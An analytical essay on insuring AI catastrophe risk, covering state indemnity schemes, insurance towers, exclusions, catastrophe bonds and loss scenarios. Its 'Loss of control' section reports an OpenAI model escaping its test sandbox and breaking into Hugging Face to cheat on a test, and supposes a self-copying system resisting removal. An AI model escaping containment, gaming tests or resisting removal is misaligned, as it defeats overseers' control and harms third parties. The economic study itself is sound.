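Business-interruption insurance could also give officials a reason to close more businesses, or keep them closed for longer, if they knew that insurers would pay. Richter and Wilson call this *external moral hazard* because the officials are outside the insurance contract. They also give an example of ordinary moral hazard, in which the policyholder makes the choice. In 2020 the organisers of Wimbledon, who had cancellation insurance, cancelled the tournament, while the organisers of the French Open, who had none, postponed theirs and held it later.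 Richter and Wilson think the insurance may well explain the difference.

Evidence that insurance changes what governments do is harder to find. Officials closed businesses in 2020 although very few were insured for it, so the closures show little about what officials would have done if insurers had been paying. Governments also paid for some of the consequences through loans and wage support, which gave them a reason to reopen. Richter and Wilson have better evidence for a related danger, that after losses occur, politicians will look for somebody with money to pay for them, as the sponsors of the American state bills did. An insurer that expects this has to hold capital against claims it never charged for, or stop selling business-interruption cover.

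## Two views of insuring an AI catastrophe

Some people who study AI insurance think the worst AI losses, like those from pandemic closures, are too large for private capital to cover, and that only governments can back them. Others think insurers can divide AI risk into parts, cover much of it, and exclude the losses that would hit everyone at once. The two groups overlap. Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, argued for state insurance in 2024, and in 2026 he was lead author of a long plan for private cover.

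### Trout's argument for the state

Trout starts from what lawyers call the *judgment-proof problem*. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion could spend $200 million on a safeguard that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard saves society an expected $1 billion, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it an expected $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $200 million.

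Liability insurance normally helps with this, because the insurer can pay more than the company could and charges careless companies higher premiums. It can't help if the damage would bankrupt the insurer too. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that many experts expect AI to pose risks of this kind eventually, including existential ones. Nobody could make the developer pay after such a disaster, so the developer needs a reason to be careful beforehand.

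The law professor Gabriel Weil had already proposed a solution. When an AI system causes a small harm correlated with a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened, so developers would in effect pay for catastrophes through their near misses. Trout doubts that this would work. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Some disasters may have no correlated smaller harms. Juries' estimates would vary widely, and a developer might decide it was safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards.

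Trout then describes how governments have handled other risks that private insurers could not carry. The United States reinsures terrorism losses and has agreed to pay damages that nuclear operators might owe. Trout gives three reasons for such schemes. First, they make insurance affordable, so more firms buy it. Second, they collect money from industry before a disaster. A government can't credibly promise not to help victims or a vital industry, so it carries the risk whether or not it charges for it. (Congress's forgivable loans in 2020 were help of this kind, and nobody had paid a premium for them.) Third, a fee can counteract the carelessness that an expected rescue encourages.

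That last benefit depends on how the government sets the fee. For nuclear plants, it calculated the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Operators paid the same fee however safely they ran their plants, so the fee gave them no reason to improve safety.

Trout therefore proposes a compulsory scheme. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify the developer. Developers would be strictly liable for these disasters, meaning they would owe damages without proof of fault, and nobody else would be liable. Private insurers would have no part in this layer, because Trout wants the government to influence developers directly.

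The probabilities on which to base the fee are hard to find. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a given size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster, and also predicts how the others will answer. The method awards a bonus for answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% say yes but the average prediction was 20%, each yes earns the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or about 0.41 points, and each no earns about −0.13. Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly if most others do, because someone who holds an opinion has some evidence that other people hold it too, and so should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is.

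Developers would still want to report low risks, since they pay the fee. Trout's remedies include paying larger bonuses, ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and making sure independent experts far outnumber developers. These measures might well produce honest answers, but a survey can't supply knowledge of a rare disaster that none of the experts has. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

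The fees would help pay for safety research, which each developer would prefer others to fund because it benefits them all. Trout would match private contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total to set the project's funding. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

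An important limit on the argument, stated in a footnote, is that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, since after human extinction there would be nobody to pay or to compensate. For those risks the scheme is really a tax on dangerous training rather than insurance, as Trout partly acknowledges by comparing it to a Pigouvian tax (a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others). For a disaster that a government survives, the scheme would also compensate the victims.

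### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the filing, as quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer may have enough "capacity or expertise" to cover it, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

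Companies must disclose such risks before they sell shares, as Boston 25 News explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Disclosure also makes it harder for shareholders who later lose money to argue that the company misled them. Prospectuses therefore tend to include every danger the company's lawyers can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's was still long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

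The quoted passage is weak evidence about insurers' finances because it doesn't estimate the loss or insurers' capital, and the word "potentially" leaves open whether the whole industry would fall short. By contrast, the insurers' trade association published numbers in 2020 that critics could check. Anthropic mentioned expertise as well as capacity, and these are separate problems, since an industry with plenty of capital may still refuse a risk it can't price.

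Anthropic has reason to know that insurers will sell little cover for AI risks. Its main rival, OpenAI, had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Both companies were considering paying for lawsuits with investors' money, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

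It could pay for much more than that. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Much of the money has other uses, since thezvi puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But a developer this rich would become judgment-proof only in a very large disaster, while smaller developers with similar models would become so in much smaller ones.

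### One large claim or thousands at once

Kevin Kalinich, who works on technology risks at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He said they could not absorb thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many firms' products depend. He called this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

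The harm from thousands of claims would depend on their size. If 5,000 firms each claimed $1 million, the total would be $5 billion, an amount insurers have paid for many individual hurricanes. If 2,000 firms each claimed $400 million, the total would be $800 billion, the entire capital of American property and casualty insurers in 2020. Kalinich's statement is therefore persuasive about the kind of loss insurers should fear, but it doesn't show that such a loss would bankrupt them. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has a reason to say that insurers can handle a large claim from one company.

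Some insurers have begun to protect themselves against AI claims, much as they did against virus claims after SARS. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary liability policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which had drafted the standard virus exclusion 20 years earlier, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes claims for both bodily injury and advertising injury, such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims for advertising injury.

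These exclusions apply to both shared and isolated failures. A shop whose chatbot defames a single competitor could lose its cover, as could a firm caught up in a worldwide failure. Insurers worried only about thousands of simultaneous claims could have written a much narrower clause, so they probably also doubt that they can price the ordinary claims.

### A plan for private cover

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argued that insurers could cover most of these ordinary claims. They focus mainly on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They believe that by 2030 one large company could buy billions of dollars of cover through a *tower*, a stack of policies in which each insurer takes one layer of the loss. Ten insurers that each accepted $200 million could build a $2 billion tower, four or five times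 the single loss that Kalinich thinks insurers can absorb.

If 1,000 companies each had such a tower, insurers would have promised $2 trillion, more than the $1.6 trillion of capital that property and casualty insurers held worldwide in 2020. Insurers can safely promise more than their capital if the companies' losses are mostly independent, as kitchen fires are, but not if one faulty model could trigger all the towers together.

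Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that they can't currently insure because too many would arrive at once, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the model. Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to handle refunds. The insurer would cover the loss if the chain set the agent up badly and it paid the wrong guests, but not if the supplier released a faulty update and agents at 10,000 companies started paying the wrong people on the same day. Like the virus exclusion, this one would protect insurers' capital but leave businesses without cover for the most widespread failures.

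It may also be hard to apply. Investigators can usually tell whether a fire or a virus closed a restaurant, but an agent's mistake often has several causes, including the supplier's model, the customer's instructions and missing safeguards. An insurer would have reason to blame the model. AI claims could therefore lead to disputes about causation like those in the British test case. Trout and colleagues recommend clear wording and suggest that insurers specify when many losses count as a single event, which matters because a policy may cap what it pays for each event.

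The plan has eight components: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and claims handling. The pricing idea is the most unusual. Insurers normally start with low limits and raise them as they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues think that is too slow, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, which makes it roughly eight times longer after a year. They want insurers to test the agents instead. An insurer could run the hotel's refund agent through 10,000 simulated requests. If it made 20 mistakes costing an average of $500, the insurer would expect to pay about $1 per request.

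Such a test measures how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but it reveals much less about a fault that lies dormant in every copy of a model and then appears everywhere at once. It therefore suits the risks that Trout and colleagues want to insure, but not those they want to exclude. This makes their plan consistent but heavily dependent on the exclusion.

Insurers would also need to know what their customers are doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot currently see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Careless firms can therefore buy cover at the same price as careful ones. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and insurers never solved this problem there. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with the model suppliers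 to monitor customers' use. This would give insurers more information, but it would also make them depend on companies whose failures they exclude from cover.

There is some sign of a market. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026, and the insurer QBE offers cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, according to AI Central. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance designed for AI. But the respondents didn't have to pay for it, and few firms bought the pandemic policy PathogenRX when it was available.

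Trout and colleagues also report that insurability is getting worse because agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability. This finding is more credible because it is awkward for people who want to sell the cover. Trout and three of the other 36 authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the business of insuring AI and would gain if the industry followed the plan. Others, including Kalinich and Weil, come from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The authors did not all endorse every claim, so the number of names doesn't show an industry consensus.

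For the largest disasters, such as biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system, Trout and colleagues suggest combining special liability rules, a mutual for the leading developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops, rather than relying on ordinary insurance.

A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, would spread risk poorly if its only members were five AI developers. Even if their losses were unrelated, the variance of the average loss would fall only to a fifth of what each faces alone. The mutual could still charge its members after a disaster. That would work better than in a pandemic, because a single developer might cause the disaster and leave the other four able to contribute. They could contribute much less if investors then withdrew from the whole industry.

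### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Weil explain in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) how the bonds might work. An AI developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. If it doesn't, the investors eventually get their money back.

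Investors put up a dollar for every dollar of cover at the start, so a bond can't fail to pay in the way an insurer can. Raising that much money makes the cover expensive.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for a new and poorly understood risk, which gives a coupon of 10–14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

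The initial amount is about the same as the single loss that Kalinich says insurers can already absorb. Even $5 billion is small compared with the cash that developers like Anthropic hold. For some time, the bonds would therefore do little to pay for an extreme catastrophe, but they might be more useful for improving safety. Independent assessors would rate each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with worse ratings would pay higher coupons.

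One objection is that buyers can't judge the risk. Reti and Weil say that insurers can't price extreme AI risk because it has no stable record of past damage, and they concede that the true probability is "highly uncertain". Hedge funds have no better record to work from. A 12% coupon is generous if the chance of losing everything is 2% a year, but if the chance is 10%, most of the coupon only covers expected losses.

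Investors would learn little from ten years without a payout about whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.5%, although the first is four times as large. The chance of no payout in that time is 82% at the higher risk and 95% at the lower. The models would also have changed many times over those ten years.

Reti and Weil answer that developers would have to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits, and that investors such as hedge funds are used to pricing unlikely events. Audits would help investors tell a careful developer from a careless one, but would help less in estimating how often even a careful developer causes a catastrophe. The price of the bond depends on both. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. They may be right, but investors could also stay away because they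 had no idea what the risk was, or because an AI disaster would also lower the value of their technology shares. Reti and Weil acknowledge the second problem and suggest that buyers could offset it by betting against those shares.

The bond also needs a precise trigger. A court judgment identifies who was responsible, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment but may not match the damage. Investors could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total, though careful developers would then share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. One commenter on the proposal objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts or industry, but this objection applies to every kind of insurance. Another asked what would happen if a person set off a biological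 weapon that an AI system had helped them obtain. Better drafting might deal with that case, but the bond would then cover less.

### Sorting the losses

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, co-wrote the 2020 study that judged pandemic closures uninsurable on six of nine criteria. In 2026 he published a similar assessment of AI with more mixed results, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, some liability claims, and cyberattacks that use AI. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that affect many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events with little history.

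Eling drew on four databases in which reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year. Part of that growth reflects wider use of AI and better reporting, and Eling warns against treating the figures as estimates of insured losses. The sorting is therefore a judgment about types of loss and doesn't show how much money falls into each. It closely fits the plan by Trout and colleagues.

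| Type of loss | Eling's view | Who would pay under Trout and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's agent makes a costly error | Manageable | Private insurers |
| Criminals use AI to break into one firm | Manageable | Private insurers |
| A supplier's faulty model harms thousands of firms | Much harder to insure | The firms, unless they can recover from the supplier |
| A disaster on the scale of a whole society | Much harder to insure | A mutual, bond investors and the government |

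Neither proposal relies on private capital to pay for the worst disasters. Trout wanted the state to cover risks that private insurers could not, and two years later Trout and colleagues still include government backstops for those risks. The proposals differ more over method. The earlier one bypasses insurers and charges developers directly, while the later one would put private money alongside the state's. Reti and Weil would leave governments less to do. They suggest that regulators might require developers to buy the bonds, but these would provide only a few billion dollars of cover, and somebody else would still have to pay for a larger loss.

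The third row is the least settled. A faulty model could cost businesses tens of billions of dollars without threatening society, so private policies would exclude the loss and a government scheme designed for disasters might not cover it either. The businesses could sue the model's supplier, which might be able to pay if it were rich. Otherwise they would be left with an uninsured loss, as most restaurants were when the pandemic closed them in 2020.

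## How large and how correlated AI losses could be

A faulty AI model, an AI-assisted cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of human control over an AI system could each harm many firms at once. Of these, an engineered pandemic comes closest to the threat that the 2020 closures posed to insurers. By contrast, a supplier might fix a faulty model within days, and most of the economic harm from a cyberattack could be uninsured.

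### A fault in a widely used model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the foundation models behind over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The market is clearly concentrated, but one fault would rarely reach 80% of users. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. Suppose a provider has 40% of the market, spread evenly over four families. A fault in one family would affect 10% of deployments, or 5% if half the affected users could switch in time.

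Backups work best in an outage, because everyone can see that the model has stopped. An agent that makes mistakes can appear to be working normally, so firms may take longer to switch. Suppose a bad update costs 10,000 firms $50,000 each per day. If the developer withdrew it after about a week, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, the total loss would be about $3.5 billion. If nobody noticed the fault for 90 days, the loss would be $45 billion.

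The firms using the model would lose money first, and some of their customers would too. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which models catastrophes for insurers, traces such losses through many kinds of insurance. An outage would mostly produce cyber claims. Bad advice could lead to professional liability claims, and a biased hiring tool to employment practices claims. A firm that harmed only itself might have no cover.

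*AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises customers a warranty the company never offered. Nobody has broken into a computer, so the loss falls outside an ordinary cyber policy. An insurer that looked for AI risk only in its cyber business would miss part of its exposure.

Spreading coverage across regions would not help insurers much either, since firms in Florida and Japan may use the same model. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flawed model could cause losses across industries and countries at once.

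*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It describes dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers. Using a shortened version of Berliner's criteria for insurability, it finds that the timing of a model failure is random enough to insure and that customers don't control it. But the losses are not independent, the possible loss has no natural ceiling, and few customers would pay a premium that reflected it. None of the products it examines covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers.

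Leung and colleagues overstate their point about the maximum loss, because policy limits cap what insurers owe. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, sells liability policies with limits of up to $25 million. If 10,000 firms each bought that much cover and claimed all of it, insurers would owe $250 billion. That would be a disaster for insurers, but most firms would probably lose far less than their limit. The point about independence is stronger, since all the customers use the same model.

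A shared model is only one way for claims to accumulate. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, identifies five mechanisms that could produce such losses across different kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues list six sources:

- a fault at one of the few model providers
- a failure at one of the three cloud companies that run roughly 60% of the computing behind AI agents
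- a bug in a widely used application or tool
- a weakness common to all current models
- harmful interactions among large numbers of agents
- a change in the law that makes many firms liable at once

A change in liability rules would affect firms even if they all used different models. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed the rules in ways insurers had not expected.

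### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including at airlines, banks and hospitals. No attacker was involved, and many firms' systems failed together because the firms had bought the same product. The outage is probably the best real example of how a bad AI model update might spread.

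Trout and colleagues estimate that American losses were tens of billions of dollars. The insured loss was much smaller. Soon afterwards, Parametrix, which models computer outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion and that cyber insurance would pay 10–20% of it, or about $0.5–1.1 billion. Large companies have big deductibles, and cyber policies usually don't pay for the first several hours of an outage. Many firms restored their computers before their losses were large enough to claim much.

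The insured share was well below the 46% for Hurricane Katrina but far above the 1% for COVID-19. At the same insured share, a model failure that caused $50 billion in losses would cost insurers $5–10 billion. The share could be higher if the fault lasted for months, because waiting periods and deductibles would matter less. It could be lower because some insurers already exclude failures at model providers.

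Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage is some evidence that a highly correlated failure can leave insurers financially sound. It doesn't settle the question, because CrowdStrike sells security software and its update mostly stopped computers from working, while a faulty AI agent could keep working and send money to the wrong people.

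### An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

AI has already made it easier to find the software flaws that attackers need. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. Mozilla used it and released 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Defenders got access first, but attackers will want the same ability.

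An attack that shut down a power grid would hurt the utility, every business without electricity, and their customers. Property policies might pay for damaged equipment, and cyber policies for restoring computers. Most of the businesses would struggle to claim because, like the imaginary restaurant, they would have no damage of their own, and cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of public utilities. An attack on one grid might affect one country for days or weeks, or longer if it destroyed equipment that takes months to replace. An attack through a flaw in widely used software could reach many countries.

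Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. The GDP loss is so much larger because they expect the disaster to frighten people away from AI. Insurers would withdraw cover, firms would stop adopting the technology, regulators would restrict it, and investors would sell.

These figures are based on two scenarios from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, not on a model of an AI disaster. The first, from 2014, is about malicious software, and the second, written with Lloyd's in 2015, is about an attack on the American power grid. The scenarios can show that a cyberattack might do a great deal of economic harm, but not how people would react to one that involved AI.

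Trout and colleagues also compare the scenario with the attacks of September 11, which they say cost about $150 billion in today's money. Loss of life accounted for $14 billion and property for $42 billion. Most of the rest came from a "fear factor" that changed how consumers behaved. Insurers added to the damage by excluding terrorism from their policies. Bank loans often required terrorism cover, so construction projects stopped, and airlines could not fly without it until the government stepped in.

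The comparison with September 11 supports the mechanism much better than the size of the loss. The total cost of September 11 was about 2.7 times the direct loss, whereas the AI disaster would cost 30 times its direct damage if "several trillion" means $3 trillion.

But $3 trillion spread over five years is only about 2% of American GDP, so the figure isn't absurd. Much of the loss could be growth that never happened. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise American GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain arrived evenly and a disaster prevented all of it, the country would miss about $2.6 trillion of output in the first five years. This would be a real loss, but no insurance policy pays firms for profits they miss by deciding not to adopt a technology.

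### Why lost GDP produces few liability claims

Suppose the attack cuts off the restaurant's power for a month, costing it $45,000 in lost profit and continuing expenses. A business-interruption policy that covered power cuts would pay regardless of who was at fault. Without one, the owner would have to find someone to sue to recover the money.

The attackers are probably out of reach, and the utility may have taken reasonable care. To win against an AI developer, the owner would have to show that the developer's model made the attack possible and that the developer had been careless. Even then the owner might lose, since American courts often reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money, without injury or damage to their property. They do this partly because one accident could otherwise lead to an almost unlimited number of lawsuits.

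A firm that buys AI directly has a contract with the supplier, but Bolivar reports that such contracts frequently limit what the vendor owes. Nobody could be sued for a large part of the lost GDP. If a company postpones a new factory because the attack made its managers nervous, the builders lose work but have no claim to compensation.

A disaster covered mainly by liability policies would therefore turn a smaller share of lost output into claims than one covered by business-interruption policies could. The difference would shrink if insurers sold a lot of contingent business-interruption cover, which pays a business when a supplier's failure stops it from trading. Trout and colleagues think this is probably the most important type of AI insurance after cover for liability and a firm's own direct losses. If every user of a model had it, an outage could produce thousands of claims without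 anyone having to prove fault, much as the 2020 closures would have under the state bills.

Liability can also produce claims when GDP barely changes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose pirated books it had used to train Claude, and the economy did not shrink by a similar amount. Courts also award damages for death and suffering, which GDP doesn't measure. Lost output can therefore understate or overstate liability claims, although it will usually overstate them greatly for a disaster whose economic damage comes mainly from fear.

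### When insurers' investments fall too

An AI disaster could reduce insurers' capital by lowering the value of their investments, even if they had sold no AI insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. By some estimates, AI investment also accounted for more than 1% of GDP growth in 2025. A sudden loss of confidence could therefore lower the share prices of many companies besides the one that caused the accident.

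American property and casualty insurers lost $87 billion of surplus in early 2020 because markets fell. A similar fall after an AI-assisted attack could cost them more than the claims, which would be $10–50 billion if insurers paid 10–50% of the $100 billion of direct damage. They may have paid 10% after CrowdStrike, and they paid 50% after September 11.

If most AI claims came through lawsuits, insurers would have more time to pay than in a pandemic. Liability cases often take years, so insurers could wait for markets to recover before selling shares. Cyber claims for an outage arrive much sooner. A smaller accident might not cause a general fall in share prices. If customers left one model provider for its rivals, the rivals' shares could rise.

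Markets could also fall without any accident, for example if AI earned less than investors had hoped. Insurers would then have less capital to pay for the next hurricane, even if they had received no AI claims.

### An engineered pandemic

Many experts and AI developers warn that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If the disease spread, its origin would make little difference to the businesses that had to close. As in 2020, businesses in most countries would close for months, and insurers' investments would probably fall in the same weeks.

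In another pandemic, life and health policies would pay for many deaths and hospital stays, and workers' compensation would pay some people who caught the disease at work. Ordinary business-interruption policies would pay very little, because nearly all of them now exclude losses caused by viruses. Insurers lost about $44 billion in the COVID-19 pandemic, and another of the same severity might well cost them less.

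The uninsured loss would be enormous. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. That is more than twice the World Bank's forecast of lost world output for 2020, presumably because their estimate puts a money value on deaths and illness.

An engineered disease could differ most from COVID-19 in its effect on life insurers. In the 1918 scenario, five deaths per 1,000 insured people cost life insurers a quarter of their capital. At that rate, 20 deaths per 1,000 would use up all of it. Natural diseases are rarely both very deadly and very contagious, but somebody designing a weapon would be trying to make one that is. Attackers could also release it in several cities, or release a second disease later, so the industry's estimate of a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years would no longer be a useful guide.

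An engineered pandemic, unlike a natural one, would also have someone responsible for it, and victims could sue the AI developer if its model had contributed. But OpenAI's roughly $300 million of AI insurance would pay only three cents for every $1,000 of a $10 trillion loss.

### Loss of control

Losing control of an AI system could cause anything from a brief disruption at one company to human extinction. A small example happened in July 2026. According to Laux and colleagues, an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find information that would help it cheat on the test. Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents. Laux and colleagues give no loss figure for the Hugging Face breach, and insurers may have paid little or nothing for it.

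Even an incident of this size would be awkward for an insurer. Cyber policies often treat malicious and accidental events differently, and it isn't obvious which this was. No one at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, but the model broke in on purpose. Hugging Face could claim on its own cyber policy, and its insurer might then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

A larger incident might involve a system that copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted removal. The victims would be in many countries, and most would have no connection with the developer. They could claim under cyber, property and liability policies, depending on what the system did. The losses would continue until somebody regained control, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Investors would probably sell shares in every AI company, not only the one responsible.

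People could also lose control of AI systems without any system escaping. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam message. Each correctly judged it fake, but neither checked independently, and their agreement made them overconfident about their security. If millions of agents traded with one another, shared mistakes like this might compound, as automated trades sometimes have in stock market crashes. An exclusion for faults at the model's supplier might not protect insurers, because losses could occur without any single model being faulty.

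A disaster that destroyed governments and the financial system would end the claims process. Someone has to submit a claim, an insurer has to assess it, a bank has to move the money, and a court has to settle disputes. Human extinction would leave no claims to pay, so a premium based on expected claims would include nothing for that risk, however likely it was.

### The losses beside insurers' capital

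Reinsurers worldwide have a record $800 billion of capital, according to an estimate by the broker Aon reported in Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*. That includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which comes from outside investors through instruments such as catastrophe bonds. Much of this alternative capital backs specific risks such as hurricanes, so it couldn't pay AI claims.

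Estimates of reinsurance capital vary widely. Another broker, Gallagher Re, counted $648 billion at the end of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). A few months earlier, it had projected $838 billion for the same date, according to Insurance Business' *Cedants secure double-digit rate cuts as reinsurance capital hits record high*. Gallagher Re probably defined capital differently in the two figures. Using $648 billion instead of $800 billion would make each share of reinsurance capital in the table below about a quarter higher.

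The table uses the Geneva Association's 2020 figure of $1.6 trillion for the capital of all property and casualty insurers. If that capital has grown as fast as reinsurance capital since 2021, it is now about $1.9 trillion. The two columns may include some of the same companies, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Scenario and measure of loss | Amount | Share of reinsurance capital | Share of property and casualty capital |
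|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, economic loss | $50 billion | 6% | 3% |
| Faulty model, insured loss | $5–10 billion | 0.6–1.3% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Infrastructure attack, direct damage | $100 billion | 13% | 6% |
| Infrastructure attack, insured loss | $10–50 billion | 1.3–6.3% | 0.6–3.1% |
| Infrastructure attack, lost GDP | $3 trillion | 375% | 188% |
| Engineered pandemic, American health losses | $10 trillion | 1,250% | 625% |
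| Engineered pandemic, insured loss as in COVID-19 | $44 billion | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Loss of control, extreme case | No meaningful figure | None | None |

Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out at $50 billion, the figure given for a faulty model. That threshold seems cautious for the industry as a whole. Jimenez-Sanchez also reports that 31 large reinsurers were earning an average of 15.5% a year on their capital. If all traditional reinsurers earned the same return, their combined profit would be about $100 billion a year, and six months of it would cover a fully insured $50 billion event.

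They might still not want to, because the same capital has to pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. The losses would also be uneven, so a small insurer that specialised in AI could fail in an event that barely reduced the industry's total capital. But of the losses in the table, only the uninsured ones come close to exhausting that capital, and they would threaten insurers mainly if policy wording, court rulings or new laws made insurers liable for them.

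### How far to trust the scenarios

There is no record of large AI claims on which to base these figures. Leung and colleagues note that providers have published no figures on how claims develop over time for any of the AI insurance products they studied. Two of the specialist providers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had been selling the cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses for that business separately.

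Public reports of AI incidents are more plentiful, but they mostly describe other kinds of harm. RAND found that misinformation dominates the reported incidents, while lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, Leung and colleagues found that fraud using deepfakes (faked voices or video) was the most frequent recent problem. They found no incidents of model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy that several insurers cover. Years of data on small frauds are little help in estimating how often a faulty update will hit 10,000 firms.

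Insurers have sometimes priced risks well with little data. By the 1970s, according to Trout and colleagues, they were pricing nuclear accidents quite accurately, even though few had happened. They had engineers who could inspect each plant, and reactors changed little from year to year. AI models, by contrast, change every few months, and it is hard to inspect from outside how a company uses them. Laux and colleagues explain that a scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not whether Claude is used to draft emails or to approve payments.

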